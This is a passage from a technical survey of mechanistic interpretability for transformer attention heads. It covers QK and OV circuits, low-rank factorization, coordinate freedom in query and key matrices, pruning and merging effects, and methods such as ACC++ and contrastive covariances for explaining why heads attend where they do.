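Researchers disagree about how far the two circuits can be studied apart. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) describes the attention map as "already legible", since one can plot it and see where the head looks. Oskin calls the output-value side "the opaque half" because nothing ties a coordinate of the value vector to a property a person could name. In Oskin's example, a conventional model with 125 million parameters continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin projected the outputs of the model's components onto the vocabulary, one MLP unit promoted superlatives and another negative words, which together make "worst" a sensible choice. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, and "worst" ranked below 44,000th.

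Oskin's remedy changes the architecture so that each value coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the degree to which some property holds. With extra training pressure, 44% to 62% of the value coordinates in five such designs became selective detectors. The models performed about as well as a conventional one.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*: "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". An attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced it. Oskin is talking about the pattern on a given text, while Lee and colleagues want the rule behind it, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other. But only the rule would let us predict where a head will look in a new text, and plotting patterns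 doesn't provide it.

Luger and colleagues found an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5 whose rule for where to look is clearly more complicated than what it moves. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so the head can't be matching identical tokens, as an ordinary induction head does. When they broke the attention score into features, they found that the head matches rhymes: a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The output side is much simpler. The main value feature represents a newline at the attended position, and the main output feature makes the model predict a newline, just as a head that copied literally would.

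They describe a similar division in a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. In the handful of examples they examined, its OV side always copied content from the attended token. Its QK side matched "this is the relevant content" with "about to produce that content", using quite different features for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment label and a dialogue. They haven't surveyed the head systematically.

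These cases weaken Oskin's general claim about the OV side. Oskin tried to read the heads' outputs as vocabulary tokens, and an output can fail that test even if it has a simple description in terms of features. But copying is about the easiest thing an OV matrix could do. The heads that check whether a banana is yellow do something less obvious, attending to "banana" and writing that a statement is plausible or that it clashes. Kamath and colleagues still don't know exactly what information the OV side uses to do this.

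## Low rank and free coordinates inside a head

Everything a head compares or moves passes through vectors of size d_head. In GPT-2 Small, d_model is 768 and d_head is 64, so W_QK and W_OV have 589,824 entries each, but their inputs pass through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. This bottleneck restricts which directions of the residual stream a head can use and reduces the computation needed to work with the head's matrices. It also leaves the individual numbers in a query, key or value without a fixed meaning.

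### Sixty-four directions out of 768

Take a source vector x. The value matrix turns it into 64 numbers, v_1 to v_64, and the output matrix uses these to weight its columns:

W_OV x = v_1 × (column 1 of W_O) + … + v_64 × (column 64 of W_O)

For any input x, W_OV x is a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, so W_OV has rank at most 64. W_QK does too, because its outputs are combinations of the 64 columns of W_Q^T. The expanded matrices have 50,257 rows and columns, but their rank is also at most 64, because a product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors.

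The weight matrices of trained heads seem to have the full rank their dimensions allow. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, estimated the rank from the matrices' singular values and found this a reasonable assumption.

Even so, a head depends on only a small part of the residual stream. W_K maps 768 numbers to 64, so it sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. If a vector n lies in that subspace, then W_K (x + n) = W_K x, and adding n to a source vector changes none of its attention scores. The query and value matrices have such subspaces too. On the output side, the head can write only within the 64-dimensional subspace that the columns of W_O span. (Layer normalization is a small exception, since adding n changes the divisor.)

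The head's four matrices can each use a different subspace. In the toy head for "the dogs bark", each subspace is a line. The query matrix reads "verb", the key matrix reads "noun", the value matrix reads "plural", and the output matrix writes "plural".

In the models Elhage and colleagues consider, d_head is between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. But the heads can't all have separate subspaces, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have 9,216 output directions in total, 12 for every dimension of the stream. A head also picks up part of almost any vector, since a randomly oriented vector has on average a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace.

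The rank limit also rules out many tables of attention scores. Suppose a head needs to attend only to earlier copies of the current token. The ideal expanded QK matrix would have one large number repeated along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be 50,257. A head can only approximate this matrix. If each token used the same random 64-dimensional unit vector for its query and its key, with a different vector for each token, the diagonal entries would be 1 and the others would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/8. The head would usually attend to the copy, but some unrelated tokens would also get fairly high scores.

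Taking the embedding as given, we can count how many numbers determine an expanded QK matrix. It depends on the model only through W_QK, a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64. One can choose 64 independent columns freely, which takes 64 × 768 numbers. Each of the other 704 columns is then a combination of these, with 64 coefficients. The total is

64 × 768 + 704 × 64 = 2 × 64 × 768 − 64² = 94,208

The expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, roughly 27,000 for each free parameter. Training therefore can't adjust one entry without changing others, so a surprising entry may be a side effect of useful ones elsewhere.

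### Computing with thin factors

Because of the low rank, nobody has to build the large matrices to study them. Elhage and colleagues recommend finding the narrowest point in a chain of matrix multiplications and splitting the chain there into two factors. For the expanded OV matrix this gives

W_U W_OV W_E = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E) = AB

where A is 50,257 by 64 and B is 64 by 50,257. This factored form takes 6.4 million numbers to store. Any single entry of the full matrix is the product of one row of A with one column of B, which takes 64 multiplications.

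The eigenvalues also come from a small matrix, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose that AB v = λv with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives

BA (Bv) = λ (Bv)

so λ is an eigenvalue of BA as well, with eigenvector Bv. (Bv can't be zero, because then AB v would be zero too.) The same argument works in the other direction. For example, if A is the column (1, 2)^T and B is the row (3, 1), then AB has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), with eigenvalues 5 and 0, while BA is the single number 3 + 2 = 5.

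For a head in GPT-2 Small, BA is 64 by 64. AB has the same 64 eigenvalues, plus 50,193 zeros. Standard eigenvalue routines take time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, so using BA instead of AB reduces the time for this step by a factor of about 480 million. If w is an eigenvector of BA with a nonzero eigenvalue, then Aw is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue, so the tokens involved are easy to recover.

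Singular values need a different method. Write A = U_A R_A and B^T = U_B R_B, where U_A and U_B each have 64 perpendicular columns of length 1, and R_A and R_B are 64 by 64. Then

AB = U_A (R_A R_B^T) U_B^T

U_A and U_B preserve lengths and angles, so AB has the same singular values as the small matrix in the middle, apart from zeros. Multiplying the small matrix's singular vectors by U_A and U_B gives the singular vectors of AB, which researchers use to look for interpretable directions in a head.

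### A norm that changes with the order

Changing AB to BA preserves the eigenvalues and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but not the singular values. Elhage and colleagues discovered after publication that their software didn't account for this, and they published a correction to one figure.

The figure showed composition between heads in a two-layer attention-only model, that is, how strongly each head in the second layer reads what each head in the first layer has written. A second-layer head can read this through its queries, keys or values. For the keys, with a as the first-layer head and b as the second-layer head, they measured

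‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

and by default subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

The product in the numerator is (W_Q^b)^T W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a. To save time, the library moved factors from one end of this product to the other, which is correct for a trace or eigenvalues but not for singular values. Elhage and colleagues think the programmer may have applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values by mistake.

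A two-dimensional example is enough to show that the rule fails. Let A = (1, 0)^T and B = (0, 1). Then AB has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its Frobenius norm is 1. But BA = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so its norm is 0. The eigenvalue rule still holds, since AB has no eigenvalue other than 0. A correct shortcut exists and is just as fast:

‖AB‖² = trace of (A^T A)(B B^T)

Both brackets are small matrices. In the example each equals 1, which gives the right norm.

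The library had actually computed the norm of W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a (W_Q^b)^T, or of the same four matrices starting from W_V^a. Either way, the product has two smaller factors. W_K^b W_O^a compares what head a writes with what the keys of head b read, and W_V^a (W_Q^b)^T compares what the values of head a read with what the queries of head b read. The faulty norm can be large only if there is overlap in both comparisons.

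An induction head and the previous-token head it depends on meet both conditions. The induction head's keys read what the previous-token head has written, and its queries read token identity, as do the previous-token head's values. The faulty figure was therefore good at detecting induction but filtered out other composition.

In the original figure, the only significant composition was through keys, between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. That link is just as strong in the corrected figure, but there are others. Mainly, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model is more complicated than the paper first suggested. Separate evidence supports the conclusion that composition through values matters little in this model. Elhage and colleagues had already removed its effect and found that the loss hardly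 changed.

### Changing the coordinates

The 64 numbers in a key are intermediate results, and a head could use quite different ones to do the same job. Let M be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix. Replace W_K with M W_K, and replace W_Q with M^{-T} W_Q, where M^{-T} is the transpose of the inverse of M. The QK matrix stays the same:

(M^{-T} W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

The value and output matrices have the same freedom, with any invertible matrix N of their own:

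(W_O N^{-1})(N W_V) = W_O W_V

If a head has biases for its queries, keys or values, they have to change along with the matrices. The head then computes the same attention pattern and output as before. This is the only freedom in choosing W_Q and W_K for a given W_QK, because if two pairs of query and key matrices have the same product of rank 64, some M turns one pair into the other. M has 64² = 4,096 entries, which is the difference between the 98,304 numbers in W_Q and W_K and the 94,208 free parameters of W_QK.

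Suppose d_head is 2 and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. If M multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine drops to 0.10. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 instead would give (10, 0) and (10, 1), with a cosine above 0.99. Neither change affects the scores. For example, a query of (2, 3) has dot products of 2 and 5 with the original keys. Under the first change, the query becomes (2, 0.3), and its dot products with the new keys are still 2 and 5.

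| Changes with the coordinates | Stays the same |
|---|---|
| A single coordinate of a query, key or value | Attention scores, the attention pattern and the head's output |
| The norm of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O by itself | W_QK and W_OV, with their eigenvalues, singular values and singular vectors |
| The cosine between two keys, in one head or in different heads | The subspaces that W_Q, W_K and W_V read and that W_O writes to |

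The subspaces stay the same because each row of M W_K is a linear combination of the rows of W_K, and multiplying by M^{-1} recovers the original rows. Cosines between the keys of different heads are the least meaningful, since each head can have its own M.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that replacing the ordinary dot product with another fixed inner product doesn't make lengths and angles independent of the choice of coordinates. Multiplying all keys by c multiplies any inner product between them by c², so only the zero inner product gives the same values in all coordinates. Yao and colleagues conclude that the lengths and angles of queries and keys aren't properties of the model. Their argument doesn't apply to angles in the residual stream, which M doesn't change. Rotary encoding allows fewer choices of M, but according to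 them the conclusion still holds.

One way to avoid the problem is to describe a head only through vectors of size d_model. McCormick (2025) merges the matrices and works with the vectors W_OV x_source, which McCormick calls the "message", and W_QK^T x_dest, which the head compares with every source. Neither vector depends on M or N, so it makes sense to compare them across a model's heads.

The freedom to choose M and N makes only about 1.2 million parameters redundant across all the heads of GPT-2 Small, or 1% of the model. In most heads, M could turn a 64 by 64 block of W_Q into the identity, but the other 704 columns would remain.

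Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, trained small GPT-style models without any query weights. Each head's query was a slice of 64 numbers from the normalized residual vector. One such model with 117 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 124 million. The rest of the model had to learn to put suitable information into each slice, so removing the query weights is more than a change of coordinates. The comparison may favor the smaller model, because Karbevski and Mijoski searched for a good learning rate for the models without query weights but kept the usual rate for the standard ones.

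### Comparing heads by subspace

Elhage and colleagues' composition measure uses only the products, so it doesn't depend on M or N if one computes the norm correctly. Yamagiwa and colleagues object that it gives most weight to directions with large singular values, so two heads can score highly because they share a few strong directions, even if they have little else in common.

Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the singular values and compares only subspaces. To measure how much an earlier head could affect a later head's queries, it compares the subspace the earlier head writes to with the subspace the later head's query matrix reads. The first angle is the smallest between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, for 64 angles in total. The Projection Kernel is the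 sum of their squared cosines. It is 64 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random subspaces of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measure on heads with known functions. Most of the labels came from earlier research on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. In GPT-2 Small, 36 of the 144 heads were labelled. They computed the similarity of all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers, ranked the pairs, and checked whether labelled heads appeared near the top. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads are labelled.

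Averaged over queries, keys and values, the Projection Kernel scored 0.395 and the composition measure scored 0.265, which is hardly better than chance. The Projection Kernel also did better in two other small models, scoring 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Over all pairs in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlations between the two measures are between 0.84 and 0.89, but among pairs that either measure places in its top 3%, they are between −0.25 and 0.19. So the choice of measure matters most for the highest-scoring pairs, which a researcher would look at first.

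The Projection Kernel's advantage doesn't hold for every type of link. For links from outputs to values in GPT-2 Small, it scored only 0.289, while two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.4. The test also counts every unlabelled head as a wrong answer, although Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that such heads may work together on tasks nobody has labelled. And because the Projection Kernel ignores singular values, a direction that a head barely reads counts as much as its strongest one.

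The measure did lead to one discovery. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. When Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at its attention pattern, they found that each token mostly attends to itself. They don't yet know what such a head contributes beyond what the residual stream already carries.

### Gradient rankings that depend on the coordinates

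Ignoring this freedom can cause practical problems. Engineers sometimes shrink a model by pruning, which means removing the heads that seem to matter least. One way to rank heads is by the size of their gradients, which measure how steeply the loss changes when the weights change slightly. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the function a model computes doesn't determine this ranking.

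The simplest choice of M multiplies a head's W_Q by c and divides its W_K by c. A given change to the new query weights has 1/c of its former effect, so the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c, while the key gradient grows by the same factor. A large enough c makes the head's combined gradient arbitrarily large. Kim proves that this rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the model's output, as long as all the gradients involved are nonzero.

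Kim then rescaled the heads of trained text classifiers and checked that their predictions stayed the same. In 66 tests on single layers, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest gradients after it had a median of one head in common. In 14 other tests, Kim rescaled every layer, ranked all heads together and removed the 15% with the smallest gradients. The most extreme case was an ELECTRA model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. The original and the rescaled version each lost 22 heads, 4 of which differed. After the removal, the original classified 50.92% of the validation examples correctly, close to guessing, and the rescaled version 94.84%.

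The rescaled version did better by luck, because the rescaling wasn't designed to find better heads to remove. Kim's remedies include balancing each pair of matrices so that their norms match before computing gradients, and removing each head in turn to measure the effect directly. Both selected the same heads before and after rescaling in every test where Kim applied them. But Kim warns that pruning by balanced gradients can still harm accuracy, even when the selection is consistent.

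Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Karbevski and Mijoski point out that this penalty favours some choices of M over others. A head that fully minimized it for a given W_QK would have query and key matrices of equal norm. Kim checked eight public models and found them close to this state, with factors between 0.837 and 1.077 needed to balance the matrices. So in an ordinary trained model that nobody has deliberately rescaled, the norm of W_Q gives some indication of the size of W_QK, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

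Milder rescaling also changes head rankings less on average. In 324 tests on a DistilBERT model, the mean overlap among the top three heads was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with aggressive rescaling. Still, in one test of pruning after a mild change to the value and output matrices, the two versions differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. Some compression tools rescale matrices as a first step, so the problem can arise unintentionally.

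### Merging and rounding

The same freedom causes problems when someone merges two separately trained models by averaging their weights. Suppose a head in one model has the matrices W_Q and W_K, and the matching head in the other has −W_Q and −W_K. Both heads have the same QK matrix because the minus signs cancel. But their query matrices average to zero, as do their key matrices, so the merged head would give every source the same score.

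In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) match the heads of two models by comparing W_QK and W_OV instead of the separate matrices. They choose the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between these products.

The subspaces and singular vectors that M leaves unchanged are meaningful within one model, but they change if the residual stream is rotated. Comparing them between two models therefore requires first rotating one model's residual stream to match the other's. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that the residual streams of nine separately trained copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, differ by what looks like a random rotation. A feature-finding tool trained on one copy failed on the others, but it worked almost as well on them as on the original once McCann fitted one rotation per pair of copies.

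Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also search for the best M and N in each head, using gradient descent to lower the loss of models on the straight line between the two sets of weights. Their main measure is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two original models. For two ViT-Base image models, the barrier was 6.57 without any alignment, 0.82 with the full method, and 1.48 with every step except M and N. For two language models with 160 million parameters, it was 6.28 without alignment, 0.18 with the full method, and 0.37 without M and N. In the language models, leaving out only M didn't change the barrier, so all of the gain from these two matrices came from N, on the value-output side.

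The freedom to choose coordinates is useful in quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights, and often activations, to a few bits. The rounding error depends on the coordinates even though the exact computation doesn't, because one unusually large number forces a coarse step size on all the numbers that share its scale. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, therefore learn a rotation of each head's value coordinates that spreads large numbers more evenly, and a similar rotation inside the MLP layers. They use rotations rather than arbitrary invertible matrices because rotations leave the weight-decay penalty unchanged. They don't rotate queries and keys because rotary encoding allows too few rotations there to help much.

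With weights rounded to 4 bits, the method lowered the perplexity of Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 25.62 to 16.76 and that of LLaMA-2 7B from 11.16 to 5.45. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning the models for just as long without the rotations made perplexity worse, so the gain comes from the new coordinates. But Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens and didn't separate the effects of the value and MLP rotations. On five reasoning benchmarks, with activations also rounded to 4 bits, average accuracy rose from 39.7% to 42.3% for Qwen and fell from 60.4% to 59.4% for LLaMA.

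## Breaking the two matrices into interpretable directions

The coordinates of a head's queries and keys are arbitrary, so explaining why it attends to a token requires more meaningful directions. Researchers have computed such directions from W_QK itself, derived them from queries and keys that differ in one chosen property, and taken them from large dictionaries of features. Each approach splits an attention score into a sum of smaller terms that people can inspect. Researchers can also use singular vectors and features to decompose W_OV.

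### Singular vectors as pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of at most d_head matrices of rank 1:

W_QK = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_k^T

The singular values σ_k are positive. The vectors u_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v_k. Substituting the sum into the numerator of the attention score gives

x_dest^T W_QK x_source = sum over k of σ_k (x_dest · u_k)(v_k · x_source)

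Each term is the product of the destination vector's component along u_k, the source vector's component along v_k, and a fixed strength σ_k. The toy head for "the dogs bark" has a single term, in which σ is 4, u is the "verb" direction and v is the "noun" direction. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 terms. Changing the coordinates of queries and keys doesn't affect these terms.

Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves a term unchanged, so a term is positive when both components are positive and also when both are negative. One pair of directions could therefore encode two unrelated matches, for example verbs with nouns when both components are positive and closing brackets with opening brackets when both are negative.

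If singular vectors correspond to the things that make a head attend, only a few of the 64 terms should be large for any given pair of tokens. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that this is very often true in GPT-2 Small.

### Tracing an attention weight to its causes

A year later, Franco and Crovella (2025) built on this observation in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* with a tracing method called attention-causal communication (ACC). Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, says that when a head attends to a token, the method aims to find the fewest earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

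The softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on all the scores. ACC replaces the weight with a linear quantity, relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of the other sources. If one of n sources gets more than an equal share of the attention, 1/n, its relative attention is positive. If its score were no higher than the average of the others, the others' exponentials would average at least as much as its own, because the exponential function curves upward, and its weight would be at most 1/n.

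Relative attention splits along the singular vectors just as a score does. ACC keeps the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total, then the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions in those directions add up to the same total. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompts. Some of the directions it found are "control signals", which are responsible for attention sinks.

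ACC selects directions and components separately, so it can't tell which component matters in which direction. Its linear substitute for the softmax also lets in components that hardly affect the weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address both problems in a new version, ACC++. On the destination side it works like this:

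1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Write the destination's residual vector as the sum of what the embedding, the earlier heads and the earlier MLP layers have added to it.
3. Project each of these additions onto each u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and it makes a known contribution to the score of every source.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. Remove them from the top, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

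The source-side calculation uses the v_k instead, and removes each candidate from all source positions at once because the positions compete for attention. ACC++ first folds any biases and rotary rotations into the residual vectors, so that the same W_QK applies at every position. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) comes after 108 heads, 9 MLP layers and the embedding. Pairing each of these 118 components with each of the 64 directions gives 7,552 candidates.

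Suppose one of ten sources scores 4 and the others score 0, so its attention weight is 0.86. If the top candidate contributes 2 to that score and nothing to the others, removing it lowers the weight to 0.45. Removing a second candidate that contributes 1.2 lowers it to 0.20. If the threshold is 0.25, the weight is now below it, and these two signals make up the explanation. A candidate that adds 3 to all ten scores is left out because removing it doesn't change the weights.

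The threshold is a constant, between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of available sources. Franco and colleagues call this rule a heuristic. They chose the range because the distribution of attention weights bends there in the models they examined. Lower thresholds give larger circuits.

To trace a whole prompt, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. It explains the attention of the heads among them, which brings in earlier heads, and repeats the step for those heads until none are left. The resulting circuit is a graph whose edges are signals, most of which use only one singular direction.

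The main test was the task behind most of the head labels in GPT-2 Small, completing a sentence with the right name:

| Model | Edges per circuit, ACC | Edges per circuit, ACC++ | Signals that passed the interpretability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A smaller circuit is an improvement only if the parts it omits are unimportant. Franco and colleagues found that the ACC++ circuits overlap with previously published ones about as well as the ACC circuits do. Altering the selected signals changed the model's task performance more than altering random signals did, even though it barely changed the residual vectors (cosine similarities with the originals were close to 0.99).

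The interpretability test used the 40 short passages in which each signal was strongest. A language model described the pattern, and a judge model then received 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones and decided which fitted the description. A signal passed if the judge accepted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests.

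The median accuracy was only 0.70 in GPT-2 Small and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B, where guessing would give 0.50. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are built for interpretability, had reached 0.76 in earlier work. Part of the shortfall may come from ranking passages by the product of the two components. This product is large when both components are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so the strongest passages for one signal may mix two patterns.

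Some descriptions helped explain differences between prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 in layer 9 attends to "Kelly" because of it. When the correct name comes first, the same head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A list of the heads involved wouldn't show this difference. GPT-2 Small's circuits fall into two clear groups by name order, while Pythia-160M's depend more on wording.

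ACC++ explains where heads attend, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. If a head attends to a city because an MLP layer marked it as a capital, the circuit ends at that layer.

### When singular vectors match features

The definition of a singular vector doesn't involve meaning, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why singular vectors should align with a model's features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that should attend whenever one particular feature was in the destination and another in the source. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along these two features. The same happened with 20 pairs of features at once, in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions.

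They also proved a result for a head that has only one pair of features to match. Let f be the destination feature in that pair, and let Σ be the sum of g g^T over all features g that can occur at the destination. The trained W_QK has rank 1, and its left singular vector is proportional to Σ^{-1} f. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along f; otherwise it tilts away from f. The source side works the same way.

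A two-dimensional example shows where the tilt comes from. Suppose the head attends to the feature f = (1, 0) but not to the distractor g = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ^{-1} f is proportional to (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to g, so g has no effect on the score, and its cosine with f is 0.8. The singular vector is the direction the head reads, so it can differ from the feature's own direction when the head has to ignore a distractor.

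To gauge the size of the tilt in practice, Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly features spread in GPT-2 and imposed similar unevenness on their toy model, holding the features fixed. The mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which is close enough to be useful, though correcting for Σ improved the match considerably.

For real models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true features in advance. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues counted how many singular-vector terms are needed to reach a head's relative attention. For the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough, but some heads needed more. The sparsity disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and left the singular values unchanged, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it. The count can make attention look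 somewhat sparser than it is, because it ignores terms that cancel. For example, if the terms are 5, 4 and −5, the total is 4, which the first term alone reaches, so the count is one.

Even if these results hold more widely, several problems remain with treating singular vectors as features:

- Singular vectors must be perpendicular. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 can't both be left singular vectors of the same head. In the toy model the features moved apart during training, but features in a language model must serve many heads and MLP layers at once.
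- Equal singular values leave the vectors undetermined. If σ_1 = σ_2, one can rotate u_1 and u_2 within their plane, rotate v_1 and v_2 to match, and get another valid decomposition. The 20-pair experiment avoided this, because its target scores ran from 26 down to 7 without a tie.
- There are at most d_head pairs. When a toy head had more features to match than dimensions, some features shared directions, although most singular vectors still aligned with one feature.

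The decomposition also doesn't depend on the data, so a direction with a large singular value may contribute little because residual vectors rarely have a component along it. Franco and colleagues found that the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the directions with the largest singular values could discard terms needed for the explanation. ACC and ACC++ account for the data by multiplying in the residual vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues instead learn rank-one parts of the weights from the model's behaviour on data.

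Singular vectors depend on how the coordinates of the residual stream are scaled. Suppose a feature is (1, 1) and a head reads along the same direction. If we double the second coordinate everywhere in the stream and halve every weight that reads it, the model computes the same thing, leaving layer normalization aside. But the feature is now (1, 2), the head reads along (1, 0.5), and their cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Researchers make the same kind of change in real models when they fold layer normalization gains into the weights, because this stretches some coordinates of W_QK more than others.

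### Contrasting queries and keys

Lee and colleagues start from a property that might influence attention, such as the category of a word. For each query they take one key that matches it in this property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then compute

ΔC = average of q k_match^T − average of q k_mismatch^T

This is a d_head by d_head matrix, which they call a contrastive covariance. Whatever contributes equally to both averages cancels.

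For example, suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates, category and colour, and each coordinate is 1 or −1. For a query (a, b), the matching key is (a, c) and the mismatching key is (−a, c). The top left entry of ΔC is 1 − (−1) = 2. The entries that involve c cancel, and the remaining entry averages to zero if category and colour are independent. So ΔC has rank 1, and its singular vectors point along the category coordinate.

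In general, the left singular vectors of ΔC give the property's directions among queries, and the right singular vectors give its directions among keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions the property takes up by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to make up 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

They tested this on single heads trained to pick the one item out of 16 that matches a query in two properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties as long as the two together had fewer dimensions than d_head. When they had more, the head packed both properties into shared dimensions and the estimates failed. They also swapped parts of the keys between the correct item and another one. Swapping only the parts inside the two recovered subspaces moved all of the attention to the other item,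 while swapping the parts inside random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues first looked at heads that pick out the items in a list belonging to a requested category. ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention between categories, such as from a fruit to an animal, far better than swapping them within a random subspace of the same size. It didn't move all the attention, so these heads also use something outside this subspace.

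They then used prompts that place nine things in nine labelled boxes and ask which box holds the jam. A model can find the box by order (the jam came second, so it's in the second box) or by the word "jam" itself. Order took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. Exchanging either the order part or the word part of the keys moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

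The subspaces also let us roughly break down individual scores. Lee and colleagues split the query into parts in the order subspace and the word subspace, plus a remainder, and take the dot product of each with the key. The three dot products add up to the score, apart from the usual scaling. In one prompt, the head relied mostly on the word, but the order part also added to the score of a wrong box. Such a mistake is easy to miss after the softmax. If the two subspaces overlap, they count the shared part towards whichever one they remove first.

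The method needs no training, but it can find only properties that someone has thought of. Because it works with queries and keys, its results also depend partly on their coordinates. A change of coordinates preserves the rank of ΔC but changes its singular values, which affects where the 99% cutoff falls and how the query splits into parts.

### Scores as lists of feature pairs

With a dictionary of features, researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. If a_i is the activation of feature f_i at the destination, then

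x_dest = sum over i of a_i f_i + b + e_dest

where b is a constant bias and e_dest is the error that the autoencoder leaves. The source vector splits in the same way, with activations c_j. Multiplying out the numerator of the score gives one term for each pair of features,

a_i c_j (f_i^T W_QK f_j)

plus further terms that involve the bias or the errors. Kamath and colleagues call this list QK attributions. If 50 features are active on each side, there are 2,500 feature pairs, and the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. The features needn't be perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than d_head.

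Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the "Aunt Sally" prompt involves two steps of attention. In the first, heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and record at the "Sally" position that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores came mostly from a feature for first names on the query side and features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Kamath and colleagues left positional effects out of this analysis but expect position to matter when a text contains several names with titles.

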